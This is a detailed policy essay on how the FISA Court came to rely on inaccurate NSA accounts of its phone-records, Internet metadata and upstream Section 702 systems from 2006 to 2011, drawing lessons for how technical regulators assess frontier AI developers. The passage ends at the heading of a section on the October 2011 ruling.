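# What the FISA Court's Misunderstanding of NSA Systems Suggests for the Technical Regulation of AI

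## How did the surveillance court learn what the NSA's systems did?

In February 2009 the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, admitted to a federal court that no single person had fully understood the technical design of the system that held and searched Americans' phone records. Judges had approved the programme since May 2006 based on the NSA's descriptions, and the account of one automated process had been wrong since the first report. Judge Reggie Walton, who quoted the admission in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), concluded that nobody inside or outside the agency could say with adequate certainty whether it was following the court's rules. Anyone who has to approve a complicated system on its owner's description needs the owner to be honest, someone there to know the answers, and those answers to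 be relayed accurately through several people.

### The court and three NSA programmes

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA Court, is named after the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) and rules in secret on government requests for foreign-intelligence surveillance. In 2013 its eleven members were all federal district judges whom the Chief Justice had chosen for the court, and they took turns serving a week in Washington. Walton (2013), by then the presiding judge, described this routine in letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee. He also noted that until 2009 the court was housed in the headquarters of the Department of Justice, whose lawyers submit the requests.

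Under FISA, the court hears only from the government in most matters, as a judge does when police request a search warrant, because warning the target would defeat the search. Companies that receive an order can contest it. By July 2013, no company had contested an order to produce records, and only Yahoo had contested surveillance directives before the court, after refusing to comply with them in 2007. More challenges would probably have done little to correct the facts the court was given, because a phone company knew which records it delivered but couldn't see what the NSA's software did with them.

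The three programmes at issue each rested on a different provision.

After the attacks of September 2001, the NSA began collecting phone records in bulk on executive authority alone, and the government first sought the court's approval in 2006, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re application of the Federal Bureau of Investigation for an order*. It sought that approval under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which lets the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. Phone companies sent the NSA their call records every day. These records were metadata, which included the numbers, time and length of each call but not what anyone said.

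The NSA collected bulk Internet metadata, such as the sender and recipient of an email, under FISA's pen register provision. A pen register originally meant a device that logs the numbers dialled from a telephone. This programme had its own docket, and Walton was the judge there too. The NSA (2009) filed a declaration in that docket from its chief of special oversight in February 2009.

In upstream collection, the NSA intercepts communications as they cross the Internet's main lines, rather than getting them from the companies that host the accounts. It collects content as well as metadata. Upstream collection came under Section 702, which Congress added to FISA in 2008. CBS News reported in *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) that the section was hours from lapsing on 12 June 2026. Section 702 targets must be foreigners whom the government reasonably believes to be abroad.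 The court reviews the general procedures for choosing targets and handling the collected communications, but it does not approve each target.

The NSA also collected data under Executive Order 12333, which allows collection without the court's approval. The classified *NSA Alexander 2009 Shubert Declaration*, by the agency's director, Keith Alexander (2009), covers data from all four sources together. People at the agency therefore handled similar data under quite different rules.

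### The rules that made bulk collection acceptable

Those rules are mostly minimization procedures, which are court-approved limits on how the government collects, searches, keeps and shares data about Americans. FISA requires specific procedures that are reasonably designed for the purpose and technique of each surveillance. They must ensure that the government collects and keeps as little private information about Americans as the need for foreign intelligence allows, and shares it only where that need requires. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* on the 2011 applications sets out this definition and applies it to the separate procedures of the NSA, the FBI and the CIA.

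The main limit on searching the phone records was a standard called reasonable articulable suspicion (RAS). Before an analyst could search the database with a phone number, the NSA had to have facts that would lead a reasonable and prudent person to suspect that the number was linked to one of the terrorist groups named by the court. For an American's number, that suspicion could not rest solely on speech or other activity protected by the First Amendment. Software started from an approved number, called the seed, and looked up every number that had been in contact with it, then the contacts of those numbers. The NSA called this process contact chaining and each step outward a hop.

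The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Primary Order* of 30 October 2009 sets out how the standard worked. It allowed up to 125 analysts to search the records for intelligence purposes and let the holders of 23 posts approve phone numbers. Approval lasted 180 days for a US number and a year for most others. By then, the NSA had changed its software to stop chains from going beyond three hops.

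The court's approval depended partly on this limit. Almost all the records concerned people whom nobody suspected of anything, and Walton wrote in March 2009 that this alone would ordinarily be reason enough for a judge to refuse. The court had agreed because officials swore that the NSA's analysts could not do their work without bulk data, and because the minimization procedures would restrict who looked at it and when. But a rule about when software may search a database gives a judge little assurance if the judge misunderstands when those searches happen. The description of the NSA's systems was therefore part of the legal case for the programme, and an error in it weakened that case.

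### One approval, from the engineers to the judge

The phone-records order came up for renewal about every ninety days, and each renewal drew on a chain of people that began with the NSA's engineers and analysts. They had the most direct knowledge of the system, and they had it in pieces. Someone who maintained the incoming data did not need to know how each search tool worked, and an analyst could use a tool without knowing which databases it reached. (In April 2008, 31 analysts searched the phone records over five days without being aware of it.)

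Knowledge of the system next had to pass through the NSA's own lawyers. On 25 May 2006, the day after the court's first order, the agency's signals intelligence directorate asked them to agree to draft procedures for carrying out the order, and they did. The Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009) describes this step, drawing on the NSA's files and talks with its staff. The lawyers were reading a document about the system in terms that engineers had chosen and that had settled meanings inside the agency. Alexander later told the court that the lawyers and the directorate had never fully understood what each meant by the terms in the first report to the judges, and that neither had noticed. Technical knowledge is perhaps easiest to lose at this step, because the text looks complete to everyone who reads it.

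Lawyers in the Justice Department's National Security Division then prepared the application and dealt with the court, relying on what the NSA told them. Justice lawyers first learned on 9 January 2009, at a briefing at the NSA, how the agency compared incoming phone records with a list of numbers of interest. The court had been receiving reports on that process since August 2006. The department had no record that anyone else in the executive branch outside the NSA had known before the briefing that the list included numbers without RAS approval.

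Once the lawyers had finished, the FBI's director verified the Section 215 application under oath, because Section 215 is an FBI power, although the database belonged to the NSA. An NSA official gave the technical account in a declaration attached as an exhibit. The declarant was a deputy programme manager in the signals intelligence directorate in December 2008 and the head of an oversight office in October 2009, and neither title suggests someone who built the system. Section 702 applications involved even more senior officials. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence made certifications under oath, and the heads of the NSA, the FBI and the CIA supplied affidavits. Senior signatures usefully make somebody answerable, but the people who signed were far removed from those who could have spotted an error. When the Justice Department disclosed in January 2009 that the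 NSA had been checking incoming phone records against numbers without RAS approval, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2009) remarked that the searches appeared directly contrary to the sworn attestations of several officials.

A staff attorney at the court read a draft of the application before any judge did. Under the rules of November 2010, the government had to submit the draft at least seven days ahead, and it usually submitted drafts for bulk phone records earlier because the court gave those applications more time than most. The attorney telephoned questions to lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Intelligence, so even a question about software went first to another lawyer. The attorney also wrote an analysis for the judge, listing weaknesses and possible conditions. The judge then signalled approval, doubts or a wish for a hearing, and the government filed a final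 version. The final papers for phone records in December 2008 are dated the 11th, and the court's order is dated the 12th.

Carol Leonnig of the *Washington Post* told PBS NewsHour, in *Surveillance court can't stop NSA from violating privacy*, that only five lawyers served the whole court, which also had to sort through the government's notices of its own violations. Different judges could handle the same programme, because renewals usually went to whoever was on duty that week. The court kept the notes and staff analyses from each round so that the next judge could build on them. This was sensible, but it could also pass on any error in the original description.

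Every renewal application also had to include a report on how the NSA had applied the minimization procedures since the previous application. These reports were a chance to correct mistakes, but they came up the same chain as the applications. A managing attorney in the NSA's legal office drafted the first report in August 2006 and asked colleagues to check it. It contained the first description any judge saw of the automated comparison, which neither the original application nor the original order had mentioned. That description was wrong, as were the similar ones in later reports until December 2008.

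### What a judge could ask for, and what a judge could see

The court had considerable formal powers. A judge could order the government to supply any information he or she thought necessary, take testimony under oath, shorten an authorization, require reports or refuse an application with written reasons. Critics often pointed out that the court approved more than 99 per cent of final applications, but that figure leaves out requests that the government changed or dropped after a judge raised concerns. By Walton's count, 24.4 per cent of matters from July to September 2013 ended with substantive changes resulting from the court's questions or actions. He conceded that it takes judgment to decide which changes are substantive and whether the court alone caused them. The count still makes it hard to call the court a rubber stamp. It is weaker evidence that the court had accurate information,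 because judges can question an application closely without learning that it misdescribes the system.

Rule 11 of the 2010 rules requires the government to tell the court in writing about any novel issue of technology, and to explain a new surveillance technique in a memorandum before asking to use it. Rule 13 requires the government to correct a material misstatement immediately after discovering one. Both duties depend on someone in the government noticing the issue or the misstatement, so neither would catch an error that everyone there shares.

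Hearings had a similar weakness. At least a Justice Department lawyer and an NSA witness attended, and judges could question the witness as closely as they wished. At the first phone-records renewal, on 18 August 2006, Judge Malcolm Howard said he had received the NSA's report of some 18 pages the day before and had reviewed it. He then asked the witness to affirm that it was accurate to the best of the witness's knowledge. The report contained the false description, but a judge who did not already suspect a problem with the process it described had little reason to ask about it.

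The court could investigate once it suspected a problem. After the government disclosed in May 2011 that upstream collection was broader than the judges had understood, the court ordered written answers, sent follow-up questions through its staff, met senior Justice officials, held a hearing and refused part of the government's request. But the statistics central to that hearing came from the NSA's own manual review of a sample of the collected traffic.

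No judge or staff attorney had an independent way to look inside an NSA system. In a written statement to the *Washington Post* in August 2013, Walton said the court "is forced to rely upon the accuracy of the information" it receives and lacks the capacity to investigate non-compliance (The Japan Times, *Secret court's effectiveness dependent on U.S. government being honest, top judge admits*, 2013). Much of this dependence comes from FISA itself. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *In re Accuracy Concerns Regarding FBI Matters Submitted to the FISC* notes that, for individual electronic surveillance, the judge decides "on the basis of the facts submitted by the applicant" and may require more facts from that same applicant.

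Walton added that any other court is in the same position when it enforces its orders. That is fair as a point about investigators and budgets, but an ordinary wiretap may end in a criminal trial, where a defence lawyer has every reason to attack the government's account of it. The millions of people in the phone-records database did not know they were there. Without an opponent to rely on, a FISA judge could only make the government examine itself more thoroughly. Walton did this in March 2009 by demanding the results of the NSA's end-to-end review, which follows the data through every component of a system, and sworn evidence that each technical fix had passed a test. The October 2009 order also required the court's approval before the NSA introduced any new automated search, and a report at each renewal on significant changes to the systems. Both steps gave the judges better documents,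 but the government still wrote them.

### Frontier models and those who assess them

The comparison with artificial intelligence needs three terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its training pipeline consists of the data, code, reward signals (scores that training uses to strengthen some behaviours over others), test environments and computing infrastructure that produce it. A technical AI regulator is a public body that assesses frontier models or how companies develop them, whether its powers are binding or depend on the developer's agreement. It deals with a company's researchers, its policy and legal staff, and the executives who sign its safety documents. These groups correspond to the NSA's engineers, lawyers and sworn officials.

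## What did the court find about phone and Internet records in 2009?

The NSA's description of the alert list, an automated process it ran from May 2006 to January 2009, misled the court. The court had forbidden the NSA to search the phone records with any number that did not meet the RAS standard. The agency assured the judges that every number on the list had been vetted, but every day its software compared new records with thousands of numbers that had not met the standard. After the Justice Department disclosed this, the NSA examined the rest of the phone-records system and found more violations. It also reviewed its Internet metadata programme but missed a violation that affected virtually every record.

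### How the alert list worked

The NSA already had an alert list when the court approved the bulk collection of phone records. It wanted to know quickly when a terrorism suspect abroad had been in touch with someone in the United States. The agency's director, Keith Alexander, recalled in his declaration to the court that before September 2001 US agencies had failed to share information about contact between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and one of the future hijackers in San Diego. The declaration is among the court papers that Burton (2009), an acting assistant attorney general, sent to Congress on 5 March 2009.

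Some numbers on the list belonged to targets whose communications the NSA was already intercepting for counterterrorism. Executive Order 12333 allowed an analyst to target a foreign number if, in the analyst's professional judgment, it was likely to yield foreign intelligence, which is an easier test to meet than RAS. Other numbers on the list were American ones that analysts considered relevant to counterterrorism. Each day, the software compared the whole list with the phone records arriving under the court's order and with data the NSA had collected in other ways. It raised an alert if a listed foreign number had been in contact with any American number, or a listed American number with any foreign one.

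If the listed number had RAS approval, the software went straight to contact chaining in the stored phone records. If not, a coordinator in the counterterrorism office received a notice, and chaining in those records could begin only if the coordinator decided that the number met the standard. Meanwhile, the software could chain the number through other NSA databases that the court's rule did not cover. The NSA kept a separate register of approval decisions, the station table, and used it to block chaining from unapproved numbers.

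The NSA applied the suspicion test only after it had compared a number with Americans' phone records. The government conceded in February 2009 that this daily comparison broke the court's order. On 15 January 2009, only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list had approval. The NSA was comparing the other 15,900, nearly nine in ten, with the phone records every day.

Alexander stressed that none of the agency's 275 reports from the programme came from chaining that started with an unapproved number. That limits the harm but doesn't remove it. In one case, an unapproved number set off an alert, a coordinator then approved the number, and the chaining that followed produced 11 new numbers for the FBI. From January 2008, the alerts also showed analysts the American numbers involved, which the software had previously hidden.

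### How the wrong description reached the court

In its first report to the court, in August 2006, the NSA said the alert list had 3,980 entries. It said that every foreign number on the list met the standard, and that every American number either had the court's approval or had been in direct contact with a foreign number that met the standard. Even the total was wrong, because the NSA had counted the approved entries in a different list, the station table. It repeated this mistake in later reports, and in December 2008 it gave the court a figure of 27,090, although the alert list held 17,835 numbers a few weeks later. A judge would have had no reason to suspect from such exact figures that the NSA had counted the wrong list.

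The misunderstanding goes back to the draft procedures that the NSA's lawyers approved on 25 May 2006. Under these procedures, a coordinator would receive a notice when a listed number turned up in the incoming records, and would then check the number against the court's standard. The procedures never stated outright that the list contained unapproved numbers, though a careful reader could have worked it out, since an approved number would have needed no check. The lawyer who reviewed the procedures added a reminder that analysts had to satisfy the standard before accessing the "archived data".

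That phrase came from the court's order. At the NSA, it normally meant the databases that analysts search and excluded the earlier processing of raw data. The staff who designed the alert list therefore believed that the suspicion rule applied only to stored records, not to comparisons made as records arrived. In April 2006, before the court had issued any order, the NSA inspector general's office suggested that the order spell out the alert process, but the signals intelligence directorate did not take up the suggestion. Even a short description of the process would have put the question to a judge before the comparisons began.

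The managing attorney who drafted the August report seems to have been thinking of a different system. The NSA (2009) later noted that his description matched a similar process in another programme, whose name is redacted, and that the two worked differently. He had asked colleagues to make sure everything in the draft was "absolutely true" and to change his wording as they saw fit. The main reviewer in the signals intelligence directorate left the passage unchanged. Although it omitted the unapproved part of the list, the reviewer thought it was legally correct, because no chaining of the court's records could start from an unapproved number and the lawyers had already approved the procedures.

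The lawyer relied on the directorate for the facts, while the directorate's reviewer expected the lawyers to know what the court needed to hear. Nobody revisited the passage afterwards. Alexander's declaration, in the papers from Burton, names eleven people at the agency who knew, or may have known, before 9 January 2009 that the list included unapproved numbers. Five of them, including two lawyers, were on the distribution list for the reports, though Alexander cautioned that they did not necessarily know the contents.

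He then made the case's best-known admission, that "there was no single person who had a complete technical understanding" of the phone-records system's architecture. He added that this had "probably" contributed to the wrong description. His caution seems right, since some of the people who received the reports may well have known the fact that the reports got wrong. One such person could have corrected the passage by reading it closely, without understanding the whole system. The lack of anyone with that complete understanding does more to explain the violations that the NSA found later.

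In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's order of 2 March 2009, Walton quoted the admission. He took it to describe the situation in August 2006 and concluded that the NSA had still not fixed the problem by February 2009. He said the "archived data" reading "strains credulity". The NSA decided where to store incoming records and when to archive them, so on that reading it could also decide when the suspicion rule applied. Alexander had remarked that the lawyers' approval was unsurprising because the NSA handled its other collection in much the same way. Walton replied that in that case the root of the problem was the agency's decision to treat these records like data outside the court's rules. He did not decide whether anyone had acted in bad faith, but held that the failure, whatever its cause, had prevented the court and the government from stopping daily violations for more than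 two years.

The court had also ordered three NSA offices to review the programme, and Walton wanted to know why none of them had noticed the problem. They missed it because they mostly checked how staff approved numbers and how analysts searched the stored records. The inspector general's office took an interest in the alert list in 2006, but the signals intelligence directorate told it that the numbers on the list had been approved. Monthly meetings between overseers and operational staff stopped in January 2008 because managers thought they were no longer necessary. Justice Department staff attended at least eight oversight sessions without learning of the problem. At the briefing in January 2009, they asked how the alert process worked, and someone from the directorate explained it. They put their understanding in an email the same day, the NSA confirmed most of it on 14 January, and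 the court was notified on 15 January.

### Searches that analysts did not know they were making

The NSA's first attempt to repair the alert list went wrong within days. On 16 January it changed the software to delete any match with an unapproved number, and began to build a new list of approved numbers only. It then loaded the wrong list, which held the roughly 27,000 numbers marked as approved in the station table. About 600 of these were American numbers that the NSA had marked as approved without the legal review that the court required. Forty-six of them set off alerts before the agency shut the whole process down on 24 January. The NSA later counted about 3,000 American numbers that it had marked as approved without this review since 2006, which made the table unreliable as a means of enforcing the court's standard.

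Manual searches had also broken the court's rules. In April 2008, 31 analysts unknowingly searched the phone records using 2,373 foreign numbers without first establishing suspicion. The NSA had trained its newly authorized analysts in the rules, but the training could not help people who did not know that their tool was searching records the rules covered. The agency suspended the 31 analysts until they had more training. It also changed the tool so that analysts had to turn on access to the phone records and acknowledge that they were using them.

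The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court then learned that the new version had not solved the problem. One analyst had never installed it and searched with five unapproved numbers. Two others, who received access in December 2008, had made 280 improper queries by late January, apparently with the change fully in place. A later audit of all queries since 1 November 2008 found that three analysts had used 14 unapproved numbers. Each apparently believed they were searching other data. Until then, the NSA had audited queries through spot checks or one day at a time.

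The most serious discovery came on 18 February, a day after the government filed Alexander's declaration. Engineers working on the end-to-end review told the NSA's lawyers that a second automated tool might also be searching the phone records. For each number an analyst researched, the tool counted the other numbers it had been in contact with and the calls it had made or received, and gave the dates of the first and last calls. The tool usually ran in the background while the analyst used another program. The NSA had included the phone records among the tool's sources since May 2006 and had not limited the tool to approved numbers.

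The tool did not return the other numbers or show which databases it had searched. This made the intrusion smaller but harder to notice. An analyst with no authority to search the phone records could receive totals that drew on them, mixed with totals from other collection. The NSA shut the tool down on 19 February. The next day it installed a barrier that kept automated processes out of the main phone-records database and rejected manual searches that used unapproved numbers. According to the papers that Burton forwarded, the government told the court on 26 February that no further remedial action was needed.

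### The order of 2 March 2009

Walton disagreed. The review was unfinished, and he saw little reason to believe the latest discovery would be the last. He also would not treat the introduction of a technical fix as proof that it worked. He had evidence from a case before another judge, where the NSA had relied on filters to screen out data it had no right to collect. The agency had not told that judge explicitly that a configuration error could defeat the filters. A newly installed system lacked a software patch that might have prevented one of the violations. The NSA discovered only in January 2009 that the filter at one site had not worked since the site opened in July 2008.

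The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found that the NSA had violated the minimization procedures so often and so systemically that this critical part of the programme had "never functioned effectively". The court was no longer confident that the government was doing its utmost to comply. Walton also questioned the programme's value. The NSA had sent the FBI 275 reports naming 2,549 phone numbers, which the government said had led to three new preliminary investigations. He did not think opening a preliminary investigation was particularly significant in itself, and after nearly three years he wanted to know what the programme had achieved.

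He still let the NSA keep collecting the records, because the government had repeatedly sworn that they were vital and the court had already held the collection lawful if the agency followed the rules. But he restricted how the agency could use them. Technical staff could maintain the data and build and test safeguards. To search the records for intelligence, the government had to apply to the court for each number and give the facts that supported its suspicion. If someone's life was in imminent danger, the NSA could search first, but it had to tell the court by 5 p.m. the next business day.

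This moved the decision about suspicion from the NSA to the judges. Three days later, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court renewed the programme until 29 May and kept the restrictions. The renewal allowed only a few senior managers and twenty coordinators to run intelligence searches. The court approved a first batch of numbers on 17 March, and by June the NSA's audits of searches under the new system had found no violations. The process was slow, but it did not require the court to understand every tool that could reach the database. Under this compromise, the NSA still received Americans' call records, although Walton did not trust the agency to search them.

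Before the NSA could regain normal access, the government had to submit the review's results, evidence that its fixes worked, new procedures, and an affidavit from the FBI's director on the programme's value to national security.

### What the end-to-end review found

The NSA finished its report on 25 June 2009. It had formed a team of engineers, lawyers and intelligence staff, who began by drawing a diagram of the whole system, from the delivery of phone records to the reports that analysts sent out. They divided the system into eight main components and 248 smaller ones. They extracted 93 requirements from the court's March order and the government's application and declaration. The team used a standard set of questions to determine whether each system or process handled the phone records and could hold information about Americans, and gave those that did a longer assessment. It then compared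 the results with the requirements. Thirteen audits of searches and access supplemented this work.

The team found nine new areas of concern. One was a database with details of individual calls, which analysts used to check who had called whom and for how long. The NSA's compliance office had never audited the database because it did not learn of it until January 2009. However, the system had logged searches since 2006, and sample checks of the logs found no improper searches.

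In other cases, staff knew about a practice but nobody had fully explained it to the court. If one number had approval, the NSA also treated other numbers it linked to the same user as approved. Technical staff who checked the incoming records copied some numbers of little intelligence value into databases that a much wider group of analysts could use. Only about twenty of the NSA's more than one thousand counterterrorism analysts could search the phone records, but they routinely shared the results with the rest. About 200 analysts at the CIA, the FBI and the National Counterterrorism Center could also see results through a shared database. That arrangement predated the court's first order, and nobody had changed it to fit the new rules. The NSA removed the link to the database in the summer of 2008, but anyone who had kept the web address could still get in until June 2009.

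The court's description of the system's security was wrong too. Its orders required technical staff to process the phone records only from "select machines" and over encrypted connections. The NSA had designated no such machines and did not encrypt its internal connections, because it relied on guarded buildings and access controls. That may have been secure enough, and the NSA thought it met the purpose of the rule. But the court repeated both requirements in March 2009, three days after Walton's rebuke, when everyone was already paying attention to errors in the description.

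The NSA concluded that there was no single cause. The main problem was that its operational, technical, legal and oversight staff had "a basic lack of shared understanding" of the programme's full scope and design. The system was complicated, different legal rules applied to similar data, and overseers had focused on what analysts did with the records. This diagnosis fits the individual failures better than the idea that the NSA lacked one exceptionally well-informed engineer, because people in different offices knew about the shared database, the linked numbers and the missing encryption, but nobody had compared all these facts with the court's orders.

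The review also showed that it was hard to repair the system without creating new problems. The barrier installed in February stopped analysts from chaining unapproved numbers, but it also limited technical staff to searching with approved numbers, which made it harder for them to test how the software sorted incoming records. The barrier did not protect the call-details database that the compliance office had overlooked, and at the time of the report it could not yet enforce the three-hop limit. Engineers in the counterterrorism office had developed seven of the 19 analytic tools, in whole or in part, with little control over later changes. The NSA planned to move these tools into its main computing architecture and test them against standard requirements.

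Walton restored the NSA's power to approve numbers in September 2009, and the 30 October order kept that arrangement. That order also covered new automated searches, so the agency could not turn a corrected alert list back on without the court's approval.

### The Internet metadata that the NSA had no permission to collect

In about five months, the review of the phone records uncovered problems that routine oversight had missed for almost three years. Alexander mentioned in his declaration that the NSA had ordered similar reviews of other sensitive programmes, including some under FISA. The Internet metadata programme was a harder test of such reviews, although the violation there was in one respect easier to see.

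Since 2004 the court had allowed the NSA to collect certain categories of Internet metadata in bulk. The NSA had collected data outside those categories continuously since the first authorization, despite repeated assurances to the court that it was complying. The government eventually reported that virtually every record contained some data that the court had not authorized. Judge John Bates described these violations in an opinion on the government's request to restart the programme. The government released a redacted version of the opinion in November 2013.

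Bates thought it extraordinary that the NSA's end-to-end review had overlooked this, because the evidence was in virtually every record of what the agency had acquired. He concluded that the people responsible for oversight at the NSA had not done it effectively.

To discover the second phone-records tool, someone had to know that it ran in the background and which databases it searched. The Internet violation was visible to anyone who compared a typical record with the list of permitted categories. Nobody made that comparison, plausibly because the overseers usually concentrated on analysts' searches, though the published opinion does not establish that this was the reason. If so, a complete diagram of the system would not have been enough. The reviewers would also have had to check each field in real records against the court's order, and anyone who asks an AI developer for an end-to-end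 review should specify that step.

The government let the programme lapse after disclosing the overcollection. Bates later allowed the NSA to restart it on a larger scale.

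## What did the court find about upstream collection in 2011?

The NSA's upstream equipment copied Internet traffic in units that sometimes held many messages, and it took in the whole unit if any part mentioned a target. The FISA Court had approved upstream collection under Section 702 since 2008, believing that the NSA picked out individual messages. The government disclosed the actual practice in May 2011. In October, Judge Bates ruled that the NSA's plans for handling the extra messages violated both FISA and the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches. Before ruling, he needed to know how many Americans' messages the NSA was collecting this way, but nobody had counted them when he asked.

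### What the judges thought they had approved

In the first Section 702 case, the government told the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that it would collect phone calls only to or from a target. On the Internet, it would also collect messages "about" a target, which the target neither sent nor received but which mention the target's email address or a similar identifier, called a selector. The court took this to mean separate messages, and it expected the "about" messages to fall into specific categories that the government had described. It also believed that the NSA's filters would keep out wholly domestic messages, whose sender and recipients are all in the United States, except in "theoretically possible" cases. The court had approved collection in eight dockets on this understanding.

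On 21 April 2011, the NSA gave the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence a fuller account of how it acquired some of these communications. The government had filed one renewal application on 20 April, and it filed two more on 22 April. On 2 May, Justice Department lawyers wrote to Bates in *Clarification of National Security Agency's Upstream Collection* (2011) that what the government had been calling an "Internet communication" could contain several pieces of information, some unrelated to any target. The NSA could not separate these pieces, so it collected them all. The lawyers said they were still examining whether the filters against domestic messages worked on this kind of traffic.

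The government's old term covered both a single email and a bundle of emails, so a judge could read its earlier filings closely without suspecting that bundles existed. In June, the government replaced the term with "transaction", meaning a set of data packets that a device on the Internet can understand together. A transaction that carries several messages is a multi-communication transaction (MCT).

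### How one mention brought in a whole inbox

Suppose a woman in Ohio opens her webmail, and the provider sends her browser a single page with twenty emails on it. One is from a man abroad whose address is a selector. The others are from her sister, her doctor and her employer. If that page crosses a line the NSA monitors, the collection device finds the man's address and copies the whole page, so the NSA also gets the nineteen emails that have nothing to do with him.

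The device could not simply take the one email. In the Department of Justice's *Government's Response to the Court's Briefing Order of May 9, 2011* (2011), the government said the devices generally couldn't tell, as traffic passed, whether a selector was in a lone message or in one of many. They often couldn't identify the parties to the other messages either. By the summer of 2011, the NSA could recognise about 40 per cent of its upstream traffic as single messages. Bates calculated that the rest made up 5.4 per cent of all the Internet communications the agency collected under Section 702. (He described this as 40 per cent of upstream's 9 per cent share, but it is 60 per cent.)

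The filters checked Internet Protocol addresses, the numbers that route data between machines, to make sure at least one end of a communication was abroad. But an email usually travels in several legs, and the routing information on each leg identifies only the two machines that leg connects. An email from Chicago to Boston that passes through a foreign server can therefore look international.

### Five months of questions

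Bates replied within a week. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Briefing Order* (2011) of 9 May, he called the disclosure a serious concern and asked how long the NSA had been collecting such material. He also asked how this fitted the descriptions the court had relied on, whether the NSA could learn to separate the messages, and whether using them might break a criminal law against unauthorised surveillance. His earlier questions had not uncovered the problem, and he now asked whether there was anything else the court should know.

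The government answered on 1 June, and an NSA compliance official swore to the facts. The NSA had collected whole transactions for as long as Section 702 had existed, and under the temporary law before it. The Department of Justice conceded that its earlier accounts "did not fully explain" how the collection worked, but argued that domestic messages must be very rare. Apart from one incident caused by a provider's error, no NSA analyst had ever found a domestic message in the upstream data. Two small tests in May seemed to support the department's argument.

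The lack of discoveries was weak evidence because analysts were not looking. In August, the government acknowledged this in the Department of Justice's *Notice of Filing of Government's Supplement to Its Submissions* (2011). Analysts normally concentrated on messages concerning their assigned target, and checked where the other people in a transaction were only if those people's messages seemed useful. The NSA also said that technical limits had made the May tests less accurate than a manual review.

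Bates sent more questions in June and told senior Justice officials on 8 July that he still had serious concerns. The government twice obtained extra time, and the law let it continue collecting while the court deliberated. On 16 August the government gave him the results of a manual review of a random sample. *The Reclassification of Details on the 2011 Upstream Fight* (2017), an emptywheel blog post, contrasts the government's answers to Bates with its response to two senators. According to the post, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall had asked in April for an estimate of how many Americans' communications the government was collecting under Section 702, and the government refused to provide one.

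### What the NSA found in its sample

The NSA started with the roughly 141 million Internet communications it had collected under Section 702 from January to June 2011 and still held on 14 July. Of these, 13,256,067 were upstream transactions. Statisticians put these transactions in random order, and a team of experienced analysts spent more than a month examining 50,440 of them. The team's leader reviewed every MCT that might concern someone in the United States.

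Bates asked whether the NSA had skewed the sample by deleting transactions before drawing it. The NSA had deleted about 18,446, too few to make much difference to a sample drawn from 13 million.

The analysts classed 45,359 transactions, about 90 per cent, as single messages and the other 5,081 as MCTs. For each MCT they tried to identify the active user, the person whose account was exchanging data with a provider. If that person was abroad, every message in the transaction had at least one foreign party, so the analysts did not examine it further. This step resolved two-thirds of the MCTs, and closer analysis resolved most of the rest. The analysts found ten MCTs that contained at least one wholly domestic message and could not classify another 224.

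Nine of the ten MCTs came from one person in the United States. Each held ten emails, of which two contained a target's selector and three were wholly domestic. The tenth came from someone else and included an email he had apparently sent to himself.

Each transaction in the sample represented about 263 in the full collection, so ten cases suggest roughly 2,600 MCTs with a domestic message in six months. Because so few cases make the estimate imprecise, the NSA gave a range of 996 to 4,965, which Bates doubled and rounded to between 2,000 and 10,000 a year. The NSA calculated its ranges to be 95 per cent confident in all of them at once, which made each somewhat wider than it would be alone. The sample was random, so the estimate is sound for those six months even though one person accounts for nearly all the cases. It is a poor guide to any other period, when that person might have changed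 email provider or stopped writing to the target.

The 224 MCTs that the analysts could not classify add more uncertainty. The NSA had deleted 23 of them before anyone could complete the analysis, and 18 contained corrupted data. The government said it had no basis to believe that any of the 224 contained a domestic message, but if only ten did, the estimate would double. Bates accepted that the number was probably small but declined to assume it was zero.

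### From ten cases to 46,000 messages a year

The review had at first ignored the 45,359 single messages. Bates worried that some of these might also be wholly domestic, since an email between two Americans could mention a target and travel by a foreign route. He asked about this at a hearing on 7 September, but the NSA never gave him an estimate. On 13 September, the U.S. government (2011) told him that the probability of finding a domestic message should be smaller among the single messages than among the MCTs, and "certainly no greater".

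Bates used this ceiling to make his own calculation. Ten MCTs out of 5,081 is 0.197 per cent. Single messages made up about 90 per cent of the 13.25 million transactions, or 11,925,000. Applying the 0.197 per cent rate to them gives about 23,000 domestic messages in six months, or 46,000 a year, in addition to those inside MCTs.

The arithmetic is right, but it uses an upper limit that the NSA had asserted as if it were a measured rate. Even if the rate did apply to single messages, ten cases out of 5,081 give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.094 to 0.36 per cent (exact binomial method), or about 22,500 to 86,000 single domestic messages a year. There was also little reason to expect the two rates to match. The NSA collected a single domestic message only if it mentioned a target, whereas it collected the domestic messages in the ten MCTs, which did not mention a target, only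 because they travelled with a message that did.

The NSA had some direct evidence on this point. In a letter of 9 September, the U.S. government (2011) said that analysts had spent the 48 hours after the hearing rechecking all 45,359 single messages in the sample. They cleared 41,272 by technical analysis and read the other 4,087. Only 25 of the messages they read were "about" messages, and each of those had at least one party abroad. If the analysts missed nothing, the sample contained no domestic messages, which implies a 95 per cent upper limit of roughly 2,000 such messages a year.

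The NSA did the recheck in a hurry and wanted a low number, so the result deserves less trust than the month-long review, but it still seems to deserve some. Bates mentioned the recheck in a footnote and did not use the result. He wrote in the main text that the NSA "likely" acquired tens of thousands of such messages, but the evidence supports only the more cautious wording in the same footnote, that it "may be" acquiring as many as 46,000 a year.

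The NSA also had not counted messages between Americans and people abroad who were not targets, because its analysts stopped looking once they found a foreign party. Bates again had to make his own estimate. In 17 of the sampled MCTs, the active user appeared to be in the United States, which suggests about 8,000 such transactions a year. At least 1.3 million more MCTs a year had an active user abroad who was not a target. As an illustration, Bates supposed that only one per cent of these contained a message involving an American, which would add more than 10,000. He concluded that the NSA was probably collecting tens of thousands of messages a year that belonged to people with constitutional protection and little or no connection to a target.

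### The ruling of 3 October 2011

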